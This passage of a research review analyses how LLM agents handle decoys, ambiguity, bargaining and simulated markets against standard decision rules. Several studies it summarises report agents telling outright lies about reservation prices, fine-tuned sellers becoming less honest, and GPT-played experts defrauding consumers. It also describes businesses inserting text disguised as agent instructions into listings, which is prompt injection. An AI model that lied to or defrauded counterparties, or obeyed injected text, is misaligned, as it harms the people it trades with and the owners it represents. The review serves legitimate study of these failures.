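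Stoye's axioms keep two weaker forms of independence, which Anderson and Zachary put in plain words. Under both, adding an option cannot change the agent's choice unless the agent picks the new option. The first applies when no option's outcome depends on the state. The second applies when, in every state, some existing option is at least as good as the new one, though it need not be the same option in each state. The second axiom rules out most decoys, but not C, because C is the best route after a closure. The axioms show that the rule is coherent, but they don't address the case where the person who writes the menu gains from the agent's choice.

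The obvious repair is to fix the comparison set in advance. If the agent always measures regret against A and B, whatever the broker lists, then C has a largest regret of 8 and leaves the other two scores unchanged, so the agent books A. It could still book a new route if the route scored well. But the agent now ignores what it gives up by passing over a new option, even a genuine one, and accounting for such losses was the reason for using regret. With a fixed comparison set, the rule is the maxmin rule applied to payoffs with a constant subtracted in each state. The agent's designer also has to choose the set. If it still includes a discontinued route that paid 2,000 dollars after a closure, that route will act as a permanent decoy and the agent will book B every time.

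Anderson and Zachary also consider measuring regret from the median option instead of the best one, which limits how much a single extreme option can shift the benchmark. This decoy still works, because adding C makes B the median route in both states, so B has no regret.

### Decoys and language models

Marketers use a different kind of decoy, an option that is clearly worse than the one they want to sell. In the best-known experiment, which Gulko and Leung (2015) describe in *Maximin Safety*, 36 per cent of 106 people offered 6 dollars or a good pen took the pen. When the choice also included an uglier pen, 46 per cent of 115 other people took the good pen and 2 per cent took the ugly one. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) studied 3.6 million wine purchases in UK grocery stores, and note in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world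 consumer decision-making* that researchers have seldom looked for the decoy effect among shoppers who face a large and varied range of products.

A minimax-regret agent would ignore the ugly pen. Suppose the broker lists route D, which earns 3 if the port stays open and 4 if it closes, and is worse than B either way. The best available payoffs are still 8 and 5, so the regrets of A and B do not change. Gulko and Leung explain the human effect with the opposite rule, which maximises an option's smallest margin over the worst one available. Under this rule A and B tie when they are the only routes, because each is the worst in one state. Once D is listed, B is never the worst and beats A. A model's reaction to a dominated decoy is therefore evidence against regret minimisation.

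Economists sometimes assume that software is immune to decoys. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) assumes that people who compare products themselves give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, while an AI agent that chooses for them always picks the product with the highest true utility. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) assumes instead that sellers and platforms can use decoys on AI shopping agents. It relies on an earlier finding by Itzhak and colleagues that language models trained to follow instructions show the decoy effect.

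The largest recent test of independence used Jev, a general decision model that chooses one answer from a list, rather than a shopping agent. In the preregistered study *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput and colleagues (2026) compared the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival before and after adding other options. The study took 299,463 calls, according to *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), which repeats the test on an open model. Every added option moved the odds by more than chance would explain, and the shift grew with the logarithm of the number of options. However, the test used questions with a right answer, not choices between products for sale.

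Language models also change their choices when the menu stays the same. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models a choice between a standard and a premium version of everyday products, with a sentence of context that suggested either a treat or a routine purchase. In 140,000 trials, the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the context suggested a treat. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned step by step were reliably more consistent. Regret cannot explain the difference, since the products and prices were the same in both contexts.

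An assistant can also pass a decoy's influence on to its user. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025), a decoy did not make people choosing on their own more likely to pick the target option. It had a larger effect on people who were shown a language model built to help them, and the researchers do not know exactly why.

Rajput and colleagues tested a remedy similar to fixing the comparison set. They asked Jev about each option in a separate yes-or-no question, so that no option could affect another's score. This restored independence but made Jev less accurate.

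## LLM agents in one-to-one negotiation

Most agents built on large language models (LLMs) have no explicit rule for handling unknown probabilities. Any attitude they have to ambiguity comes from training, and researchers have to infer it from the agents' choices. Researchers have done this with urns and gambles, and have also observed LLM agents bargaining, where a counterparty can profit at their expense.

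### Do LLMs avoid unknown odds?

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested LLMs on a version of Ellsberg's choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unstated mix. Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. But when the researchers steered two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, towards sadness, both moved closer to ambiguity neutrality.

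Usually picking the known urn is also weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than it looks, because a Bayesian agent that is indifferent between the urns could pick the known one every time. A better test would make the known bet slightly worse, as Kuzmics and colleagues did in their experiment with students.

Other urn experiments with LLMs measure how closely a model's choices track expected utility. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026) tested this by giving GPT-4o 30 gambles on urns of 60 to 120 balls, eight of them with fully known contents. The result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Claude models did not show this dependence in a parallel test on insurance claims. A related essay, *From Insurance to Urns*, warns against reading such a study as a test of ambiguity aversion. A model might stray from expected utility on an ambiguous gamble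 because it dislikes ambiguity, has distorted beliefs or gives noisy answers.

When the odds are known, several recent models come close to maximising expected value. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and two others took a gamble in at least 94 per cent of trials where it was worth more than the sure option, and in at most 10 per cent where it was worth less. GPT-4o-mini took the gamble more than half the time when it was worth less. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 LLMs and found a similar split. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were close to rational, while conversational models' choices changed with the order and wording of the options.

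Even strong models can be inconsistent when choosing between options and pricing them. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In its example, a firm has one sales lead with an 80 per cent chance of a 300-dollar job and another with a 20 per cent chance of a 1,400-dollar job. The model recommends calling the first lead, but in a separate session it puts a higher price on the second. If an agent also traded at those prices, a counterparty could sell it the second lead, give it the first in exchange for the second, and then buy the first back for less. The agent would lose the difference between the two prices, whatever happened to either lead.

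A Bayesian agent also has to act on its own probabilities, and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) points out that an LLM may state a confidence and then ignore it when deciding. The study compared the models' stated chances of success with the contracts they accepted, and inferred their utility functions for money. Every function rose with wealth, as expected utility requires. Together, these experiments suggest that reasoning models are roughly Bayesian when the odds are known, but they don't establish what rule any model follows when the odds are unknown.

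### When one side knows more

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of LLM agents haggle over ten cheap goods. Each agent had a reservation price, at which it could trade on the open market if the talks failed. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's price was a random amount between 1.20 and 2.10 dollars and the buyer's was between 2.10 and 3.00, so a deal always benefited both. In each of up to six rounds, the agents sent a message and a price at the same moment. If the buyer's bid was at least the seller's ask, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

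Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, always pairing a model with a copy of itself. In the four information conditions, both agents knew both reservation prices, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each agent knew only its own. An agent that did not know the other's price knew the range it came from. Each model played 80 negotiations per condition. In every condition, at least 97.5 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal.

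GPT-5.2, shown both true reservation prices, then read the transcripts from the three conditions with hidden prices and scored the agents' honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. An honesty score of 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true claims, and 2 means withholding information without misleading anyone. A credulity score of 2 means weighing the other side's claims critically, and 3 means tending to trust them without pushing back. When only one side was informed, that side averaged 1.01 to 1.26 for honesty, and the uninformed side averaged 2.25 to 2.69 for credulity. When neither side knew the other's price, the Claude and GPT agents were more skeptical, scoring 1.44 to 1.89 for credulity.

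With all five models, the result was the opposite of what game theory predicts. In theory, the informed side should take most of the surplus, for example by making a final offer just inside the other side's limit.

| Model | Buyer's share, both informed | Buyer's share, only seller informed | Seller's share, only buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 per cent | 70 per cent | 68 per cent |
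| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 per cent | 69 per cent | 64 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 53 per cent | 66 per cent | 62 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | 50 per cent | 59 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56 per cent | 58 per cent | 64 per cent |

Suppose the rice is worth $2.60 to the buyer and $1.80 to the seller, so a price of $2.20 would split the gains evenly. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's average result for an uninformed buyer, the price is about $2.04. The buyer gains 56 cents and the seller, which had both values, gains 24 cents.

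Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which an early number pulls the final one towards it. The informed agent concedes towards the uninformed agent's opening price. They suggest that the informed agent's false claims are not credible enough to move the price, while an opening bid that rests on no claim is not scrutinised. In one passage they write that the uninformed side makes the concessions, but their figures contradict this.

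What each agent knows may explain its opening price. A buyer that knows the seller's limit is 1.80 has little reason to bid less, while a buyer that knows only the range may open at 1.20. If only the seller is informed, and the two open at 1.20 and 2.60 (the buyer's limit), the midpoint is 1.90, which greatly favours the buyer. If both are informed and open at 1.80 and 2.60, the midpoint is 2.20. If neither is, they open at 1.20 and 3.00, and the midpoint is 2.10, which is an even split on average. Agents that met halfway between their opening prices would therefore produce roughly the pattern in the table.

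Either way, the losing agent knew both prices and was uncertain only about the other side's tactics, so neither a better prior nor a wider set of priors over the prices would have helped it. The uninformed agents' mild credulity did not worsen their average deal, although individual lies could still benefit the liar. In one trade over a loaf of bread, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller whose true limit was $1.32 said it could not go below $2.30. The buyer, which would have paid up to $2.64, agreed to $2.30 and kept about a quarter of the surplus.

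These results come from copies of one model bargaining over goods worth a few dollars, and the judge was one of the models under test. A counterparty that doesn't concede to an opening bid could do much better with the same information.

### Training a counterparty for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues built tougher counterparties by fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. They trained some versions only as buyers and others only as sellers, against an untrained opponent.

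Training a buyer that knew both prices moved the average deal price in its favour by about 45 per cent of the surplus and lowered its honesty score by about 0.35. For sellers, the effect depended on the training method. Training with GRPO raised the seller's price by 35 per cent of the surplus and lowered its honesty score by 0.44, while training with CISPO raised the price by 47 per cent and lowered honesty by 0.72. But the CISPO seller lost more deals, so its average gain per negotiation was 18 per cent of the surplus, compared with 31 per cent for the GRPO seller.

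The CISPO seller's average price was above the buyer's reservation price, at which the buyer could have bought the same item on the open market. An untrained buyer that used to gain 63 per cent of the surplus now lost the equivalent of about 3 per cent of it. No belief about the seller could justify paying more than the reservation price, so a Bayesian agent and a maxmin agent would both have refused.

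When a version learned both roles by bargaining with itself, prices moved towards the seller instead of settling at an even split. Fewer deals closed, and in some conditions the two sides together lost up to 14 per cent of the available surplus. The messages hardly changed. In one trade over five kilograms of salt, both agents politely said they wanted a fair price, and the buyer paid 6.50 dollars when its limit was 6.17. An owner who monitored only the wording of the messages would have missed the problem, but an automatic price check would have caught it.

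### Accepting bad terms

Weak models accept such terms without any specially trained opponent. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between LLM agents over a supply contract. They tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The seller makes a product for 30 dollars a unit, and the buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers both equally likely. The buyer and seller have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

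Both agents had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money. The three weakest models accepted such a contract in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the strongest. The seller's profit is the payment minus 30 dollars a unit, so it involves no probabilities. The buyer must average over demand, but it knows the distribution. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models.

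Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, found the same weakness in five-party talks. GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reached agreement in 99.5 per cent of games but had a 67.8 per cent rate of deals below a party's minimum. With reasoning, it reached agreement nearly as often, and that rate fell to 14.7 per cent. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, report that Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in consumer purchases, where agents sometimes ignored their users' budget limits.

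Ríos and colleagues also studied opening prices, in 100 games in which a model bargained with itself. The seller's cost was between 20 and 40 units, the buyer's value between 60 and 80, and the seller always spoke first. The correlation between the first offer and the final price, both adjusted for cost and value, was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A seller that opens high may also hold out longer, so the correlation doesn't prove that the opening caused the result. But the models often opened at 50 whatever the seller's cost. The buyer has no reason to pay more than the first ask, so a seller that always opens at 50 can gain at most 20 units a game on average, half of the average surplus.

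Models can spot some bad terms. In *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a scripted buyer offered the seller's full asking price but hid an extreme clause in the text, such as a century-long right to a refund. Sellers running GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B consistently noticed the clause and refused. The test was small and used a fixed script, and a real counterparty could try again with a subtler clause.

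### Slow deals and missed deals

Caution is harder to identify, because an agent that holds out may be afraid of a bad deal or trying for a better one. Liang and Xu compare their LLM agents with an equilibrium in which both sides are Bayesian and the seller learns about demand from the buyer's offers and replies. The agents in that equilibrium would settle after 1.25 rounds on average. The LLM agents reached a deal in 98.9 per cent of negotiations but took 2.98 rounds.

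The loss from this delay depends on the discount rate stated in the agents' instructions. If both agents keep 90 per cent of a deal's value with each extra round, a deal in the third round is worth 81 per cent of the same deal in the first. The LLM agents achieved 95.4 per cent of the best possible surplus before discounting and 66.2 per cent after it, compared with 96.4 per cent after discounting for the equilibrium.

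The strongest models were the slowest, averaging 3.25 rounds against 2.75 for the weakest, but they achieved more of the surplus before the penalty for delay, 98.9 per cent against 91.0. Liang and Xu conclude that these models use the extra rounds to search for better contracts. Ambiguity aversion therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the delay. After the penalty, both groups achieved about 65 per cent. The penalty is partly artificial, since a round between software agents takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat it as a stress test.

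The same experiments suggest that a counterparty can profit from knowing which model it faces. When the strongest models from different companies met, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27 per cent of the surplus as a seller, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67 per cent as a buyer. The patience written into the agents' instructions, which both sides could see, had a much larger effect. Among the factors the experiments varied, it accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how the agents divided the surplus. An owner can therefore change how much its agent gives away by changing its instructions, without changing the model.

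Complete failures to agree are rarer. Ríos and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues found deadlocks, in which agents failed to agree although their limits overlapped. Liu and colleagues' agents ran out of time in 0.6 to 8.2 per cent of their 160 tasks, some of which involved several buyers or sellers. Their deals left 33 to 43 per cent of the possible joint surplus unclaimed. These deals covered terms such as delivery time and lease length as well as price, and the agents seldom found trade-offs that would have suited both sides. For instance, a tenant who cares little about lease length could accept a longer lease in return for lower rent. Keeping explicit notes on what the other side wanted helped. When Liu and colleagues removed that step from Qwen3-VL-32B, its score in talks with one buyer and one seller fell from 30.9 to 27.4 out of 100.

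### A Bayesian opponent model that one offer misled

Some designers give an agent a decision rule. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an agent that competed in GLEE, a contest in which agents bargain with, trade with and try to persuade human and AI opponents. A formula sets the agent's numbers, and an LLM only writes the messages. The agent finished 55th of 198.

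In the bargaining games, two players divide a sum that shrinks with each round of delay. Let δ be the fraction of its value that a player's share keeps when a deal comes one round later, so a patient player has a high δ. In the standard theory with no deadline, the player making an offer should ask for

x = (1 − δ_opp) / (1 − δ_me · δ_opp)

The agent doesn't know its opponent's δ. It starts with equal weight on ten values from 0.5 to 0.99, which average 0.819, and updates the weights according to how well each value predicts the opponent's demands. In one game, one demand raised the weighted average to 0.92, and the agent made a large concession. If the agent's own δ is 0.78, this change reduces the share the formula gives it from 50 to 28 per cent.

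Erratic opponents caused these jumps, because the agent assumed that every demand reflected a fixed level of patience. Arnold repaired it by mixing the updated weights with the previous ones:

new weights = (1 − m) · updated weights + m · previous weights, where m = 3 / (3 + n)

Here n is the number of updates so far. After the first update, m is 3/4, so the same demand would move the average only to about 0.844, and the formula would give a demand of 46 per cent. The mixing also cut the average error in estimating a consistent opponent's patience after three demands from 0.053 to 0.023.

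Strictly, the repaired agent no longer conditions on its evidence. A Bayesian could get a similar result by giving some probability to erratic opponents, so that one strange demand would change its estimate of their patience less. A cautious rule would have made the problem worse, because an agent that applied the formula to the most patient opponent on its list (δ = 0.99) would ask for only about 4 per cent.

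Caution can also lower an agent's score, as it seems to have done for Arnold's agent. In the persuasion games, a seller knows whether a product is good and the buyer does not. As a buyer, the agent originally gave sellers who had misled it another chance. In a sample of 102 games, those purchases turned out well 4.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.3 per cent for purchases from trusted sellers, so Arnold removed the second chances. But in simulations against 11 scripted opponents, the agent's average score was 0.269 with its model of trust and 0.312 with a fixed prior. Arnold regards the lower score as a trade-off for protection against dishonest sellers, but the fixed prior did better against all 11 opponents, including the one that lied about half of its bad products and the one that always recommended buying.

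When the agent was the seller, buyers bought between 60 and 74 per cent of the bad products it recommended, depending on the moral appeal in its message. These buyers were not necessarily credulous. Arnold's formula sets the rate of false recommendations at which a buyer would be indifferent between buying and not buying, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does with the judge. When the final version of the agent knows what the product is worth to the buyer, it stays at 70 per cent of that rate, so a buyer who follows every recommendation gains on average. The buyers turned down between a third and a half of all its recommendations, so some of them may have lost more by rejecting good products than by buying bad ones.

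### Credulity, caution and plain mistakes

These losses fall into three groups by what went wrong. The table also shows what each of the two decision rules would have prescribed in the same position.

| Study | What went wrong | Kind of loss | What the decision rules would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu | Weak models accept contracts that lose money | Credulity | Both refuse |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Buyers pay a trained seller more than the market price | Credulity | Both refuse |
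| Arnold | One odd demand leads to a large concession | Credulity | A Bayesian that allows for erratic opponents concedes little; a maxmin agent may concede more |
| Arnold | Distrust of sellers lowers the average score in simulations | Caution | A fixed prior does better; a maxmin buyer might never buy |
| Liang and Xu | Deals take 2.98 rounds instead of 1.25 | Caution, or a search for better terms | Two Bayesian agents settle sooner; nobody has calculated the maxmin case |
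| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | The informed side concedes to an opening price | Neither | Both know the prices, so neither rule explains the loss |

The first two losses are the clearest, and in both the agent had the numbers it needed to refuse. A profit check would do more to help an owner prevent them than choosing whether the agent uses one prior or many.

### The comparison nobody has run

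None of these studies tests the same model with both a Bayesian rule and a maxmin rule against the same adversary. The rice bargaining game would suit such a test because the uninformed buyer already has a range for the seller's limit.

Suppose the buyer values the rice at 2.60 dollars, knows that the seller's limit is between 1.20 and 2.10, and can make one final offer b. A Bayesian buyer that thinks every limit in the range equally likely maximises

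(2.60 − b) · (b − 1.20) / 0.90

which gives an offer of 1.90. The seller accepts 78 per cent of the time, and the buyer gains about 54 cents on average. A maxmin buyer that considers the whole range possible fears that the seller will refuse any offer below 2.10, so it offers 2.10 and gains 50 cents for certain. If the Bayesian buyer's prior is right, the seller gains 45 cents on average from the maxmin buyer and 27 from the Bayesian one. In this negotiation, guarding against the worst case means paying more.

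The ranking could change with a dishonest seller. If the seller falsely says it can't accept less than 2.05 and the Bayesian buyer believes it, the buyer pays 2.05. If the buyer ignores the claim and offers 1.90, and the seller keeps up the bluff by refusing, the buyer gains nothing. The maxmin buyer offers 2.10 whatever the seller says.

The test would also need to check that the model follows its rule, since LLMs can give inconsistent answers even about gambles with known odds. The most recent models in these bargaining studies include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later models may bargain differently.

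## LLM agents in simulated and real markets

An agent in a market has to settle terms, as it would when negotiating with one stranger, but it must also choose among many sellers, decide how much to trust their ratings, and often pay for something whose quality it can't check. Researchers have studied this mainly in simulated markets where LLM agents play both buyers and sellers, though a few trials have used real goods.

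### Paying for work that nobody can check

A driver whose car runs again after a repair can't tell whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. Economists call services like this credence goods. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated a market for them in which copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played four experts and four consumers. Each consumer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the expert learns which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 dollars and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 dollars and fixes both kinds. A consumer gains 10 dollars if the treatment works, and pays the expert either way. Consumers see each expert's prices for the two treatments before choosing an expert, and receive 1.60 dollars if they stay out of the market.

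In the version without rules, an expert can give everyone the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. If the higher price is p, a consumer who expects this gains on average

0.5 × 10 − p = 5 − p

and should enter only if p is at most 3.40 dollars. A maxmin consumer who knows the odds of a big problem uses the same limit, because nothing the expert can do is worse for the consumer than this.

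Erlei and Meub ran 50 one-round markets for each of four sets of instructions to the experts.

| What the experts' instructions asked for | Average prices, cheap and expensive | What the experts intended | Consumers who entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 5 and 8 | Always to cheat | None |
| The expert's own payoff | 5 and 7 | Always to cheat | None |
| Fairness between expert and consumer | 4 and 8 | Mostly to be honest | None |
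| The highest total payoff | 2 and 6 | Mostly to be honest | Almost all |

Refusing was the right choice against the first two kinds of expert. A consumer who paid 8 dollars to a cheating expert would have lost 3 dollars on average, so staying out was worth 4.60 dollars more. But an honest expert charging 4 and 8 dollars would have left the consumer with an average gain of 4 dollars, so consumers who refused the fair-minded experts gave up as much as 2.40 dollars each. They had little chance of telling these experts from the cheats, whose prices were almost the same. This loss came from caution rather than exploitation, because the experts missed out on the trade too.

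In a second version, consumers could see which treatment they got, so an expert had to charge the right price for it. In theory, consumers should then look at the mark-ups. The experts with no particular goal charged 4 dollars for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. They earned 2 dollars on the first and only 1 on the second, so they had a reason to give everybody the cheap one. All the consumers entered anyway, for an expected gain of 5 − 4 = 1 dollar. The experts maximising their own payoff charged 5 and 9 dollars, which gave them the same mark-up on both treatments. The theory assumes that an expert with nothing to gain from cheating is honest, but no consumer entered. Erlei and Meub conclude that the consumers looked at price levels rather than mark-ups.

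The second refusal was still a good decision, because fraud was widespread among these experts too. With the cheap treatment at 5 dollars, a consumer could expect to gain nothing. A Bayesian consumer who trusted the theory would have entered and done worse than GPT-5.1. A maxmin consumer who thought any expert might give everyone the cheap treatment would have refused both price pairs and collected 1.60 dollars each time.

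The consumers lost their caution when the same eight agents met for 16 rounds. As the experts cut their prices, nearly all the consumers began to enter, even though the experts maximising their own payoff still cheated almost every time. Where consumers could not recognise individual experts, they paid an average of 3.95 dollars, so each visit was worth about 1.05 dollars, or 55 cents less than staying out. Measured against the payment for staying out, this is an expected loss under the true probabilities, and it came from credulity. Each consumer had a record of its own past payoffs, and a Bayesian or ambiguity-averse agent with that record would have stopped entering at these prices.

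### Ratings, guarantees and liability

Erlei and Meub also let consumers recognise each expert from round to round, so that they could avoid one who had cheated them. This had little effect on fraud. They copied their design from a human experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in which experts left 73 per cent of big problems unsolved when consumers had no protection. That fell to 53 per cent when consumers could see the treatment, and to 36 per cent when they could also recognise the experts. When GPT-5.1 played the experts with no particular goal, all three figures were above 99 per cent.

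When the experts maximised their own payoff, the consumers earned less if they could recognise the experts, but this was probably because of which problems happened to come up. The four consumers together earned 55 dollars over the 16 rounds when they could recognise the experts and 160 when they could not. They would have earned 102 by staying out throughout. Fraud rates and prices were nearly the same in both cases. If half of the problems were big, as the rules specify, the consumers should have earned about 67 dollars when they could recognise the experts and 79 when they could not. They could have earned 160 only if about 69 per cent of the treated problems were small.

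Public ratings might work better than private memories. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, with GPT-4o playing ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds in each of five runs. High-quality goods cost a seller $4 to make and are worth $12 to a buyer, while low-quality goods cost $2 and are worth $4. Sellers can advertise either as high quality, and the platform sets the price at $8 for goods advertised as high quality and $3 for the rest. A seller who passes off a low-quality item as high quality therefore earns $6, compared with $4 for an honest high-quality sale, and the buyer loses $4.

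In every round, Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers about five known weaknesses of rating systems. Each question had one exploitative answer and one honest one.

| Weakness | Sellers choosing the exploitative answer |
|---|---|
| Selling low quality in the last round, when ratings no longer matter | 100 per cent |
| Dropping a bad reputation by starting again under a new identity | 63.4 per cent |
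| Selling low quality at the start, before buyers know anything | 43.4 per cent |
| Cutting prices to build up a good rating quickly | 23.2 per cent |
| Cheating while bad ratings have yet to appear | 16.2 per cent |

These percentages come from answers to hypothetical questions, not from actual fraud. For the question about a new identity, the researchers told every seller to assume it already had many bad reviews for past fraud. They also asked about cutting prices, which sellers in this market could not do. In the market, sellers passed off an average of 45.8 items per run out of 357 sold, or 13 per cent, although cheating was always more profitable.

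The buyers bought every item on sale, even though their instructions warned that advertisements might be misleading. This was a reasonable policy. The buyers' and sellers' total gains imply that an average run had about 216 genuine high-quality items, 95 honestly described low-quality ones and 46 fakes, so only about 17 per cent of the items advertised as high quality were fakes. Since a buyer gains 4 dollars on a genuine item and loses 4 on a fake, buying items advertised as high quality is profitable on average as long as fewer than half are fakes. Together the buyers gained 776 dollars.

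None of these market studies compares ordinary buyers with buyers told to be more suspicious, but their figures allow a rough estimate of what suspicion would cost. Maxmin buyers who thought any claim of high quality might be false would have bought only low-quality goods. If sellers had not changed what they offered, these buyers would have avoided losing 183 dollars on fakes but missed 864 dollars of gains on genuine goods, ending up with a total of 95 dollars. A buyer who only avoided sellers with bad ratings could have done better than both the ordinary buyers and the maxmin buyers.

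A guarantee protected the buyers at a much lower cost. In the second version of the market, sellers could back a claim with a deposit, set at 8 dollars for high quality. A buyer who received a fake could pay 1 dollar to claim the deposit, leaving the seller with a loss of 2 dollars on the sale. Fakes fell to 14.0 out of 461.6 items sold, or 3 per cent. The buyers' total gain rose to 1,485 dollars, and the sellers' rose from 1,234 to 1,625. The totals add up only if no buyer ever collected a deposit, so the threat alone seems to have changed what the sellers offered. Most of the buyers' extra gain came from having more genuine high-quality goods to buy, about 365 instead of 216.

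The guarantee was less effective in one of three tests in which the researchers posted bad economic news in the sellers' chat. After news of a price war, there were 8.0 fakes per run with guarantees and 9.8 without, but the numbers varied so much between runs that the difference means little. After news of higher platform fees, there were no fakes with guarantees.

Liability, which obliged experts to solve every problem, protected consumers against fraud better than any other rule in Erlei and Meub's study. Under it, all the consumers entered, even in one-round markets. But experts with selfish instructions or no particular goal charged an average of 8 dollars for either treatment, when competition should have brought the price down to 5. The consumer kept 2 dollars, only 40 cents more than by staying out. Consumers no longer lost money on average, but they gave up nearly all the surplus,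 which they might have won by refusing to pay more than 5 dollars.

The experts' instructions had a larger effect than ratings or visible treatments. Over repeated rounds, experts told to care about fairness left fewer than 5 per cent of big problems unsolved. But the owner of a consumer agent doesn't write the expert's instructions and has no obvious way to check them.

### Fast sellers and false credentials

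*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger simulated market built at Microsoft. Its bigger version has agents for 100 customers and 300 restaurants or contractors. A customer might want two dishes from a place with live music. Their agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays for one. The order is worth twice the usual price of the items if it meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise. An agent that orders a 20-dollar meal from a restaurant without live music loses the full 20 dollars.

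Agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result when the search tool returned the three best matches. They did worse when they had to write their own searches, and worse still with longer lists of results. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of results from 3 to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

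All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues report that this gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Suppose a meal that meets every requirement is worth 40 dollars to the customer. The first restaurant to reply asks 22 dollars, and a slower one would ask 18, so an agent that accepts at once gives up 4 dollars. If the first offer stays open, neither a Bayesian agent nor a maxmin agent has reason to accept before seeing the second, so accepting at once is an error. It becomes exploitation, meaning that a designer takes the surplus, once a restaurant knows about the habit and charges more for a quick reply.

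Bansal and colleagues then had some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents through descriptions containing invented awards, made-up customer numbers, frightening claims about rivals, and text disguised as instructions to the agent. According to Joshua Berkowitz's *Magentic Marketplace is Shaping the Future of Agentic Digital Markets*, a blog summary of the study, only a few models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, resisted every method. Claude Sonnet 4 also lost the most from longer lists of results, so a model that resisted manipulation could still shop poorly.

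An invented award should not sway a skeptical Bayesian agent, or a maxmin agent that allows for the claim being false. A scare story about a rival is more dangerous to the maxmin agent. Suppose the 22-dollar restaurant claims that its cheaper rival often gets orders wrong, and the agent allows for a 30 per cent chance of this. In the worst case, the rival's meal is worth 0.7 × 40 − 18 = 10 dollars after its price, compared with 18 for the accuser's, so the agent buys from the accuser and pays 4 dollars more than it needed to. It could avoid this by allowing for the same chance that the accuser gets orders wrong. A Bayesian agent that expects every restaurant to say such things about its rivals learns nothing from the claim and buys the cheaper meal. Neither rule helps against text disguised as instructions, because an agent that obeys the text has stopped following its rule.

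### Trials with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents, each with a budget of 100 dollars, then advertised, haggled and closed deals for a week without consulting the employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

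The company ran four copies of the market simultaneously, and only one of them counted. In two copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Participants with an Opus agent also completed about two more deals each.

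In one example, the Haiku agent asked 40 dollars for a lab-grown ruby and let a buyer talk it down to 35. The Opus agent asked 60, and several interested buyers bid the price up to 65. The Haiku agent does not seem to have believed anything false about the buyer, but it asked too little, and its owner got 30 dollars less than the Opus agent obtained. With the stronger model as the benchmark, that difference is surplus lost to the other side. If the agents kept to their owners' price limits, the owners still gained from each trade, so the weaker agents did not suffer an expected loss.

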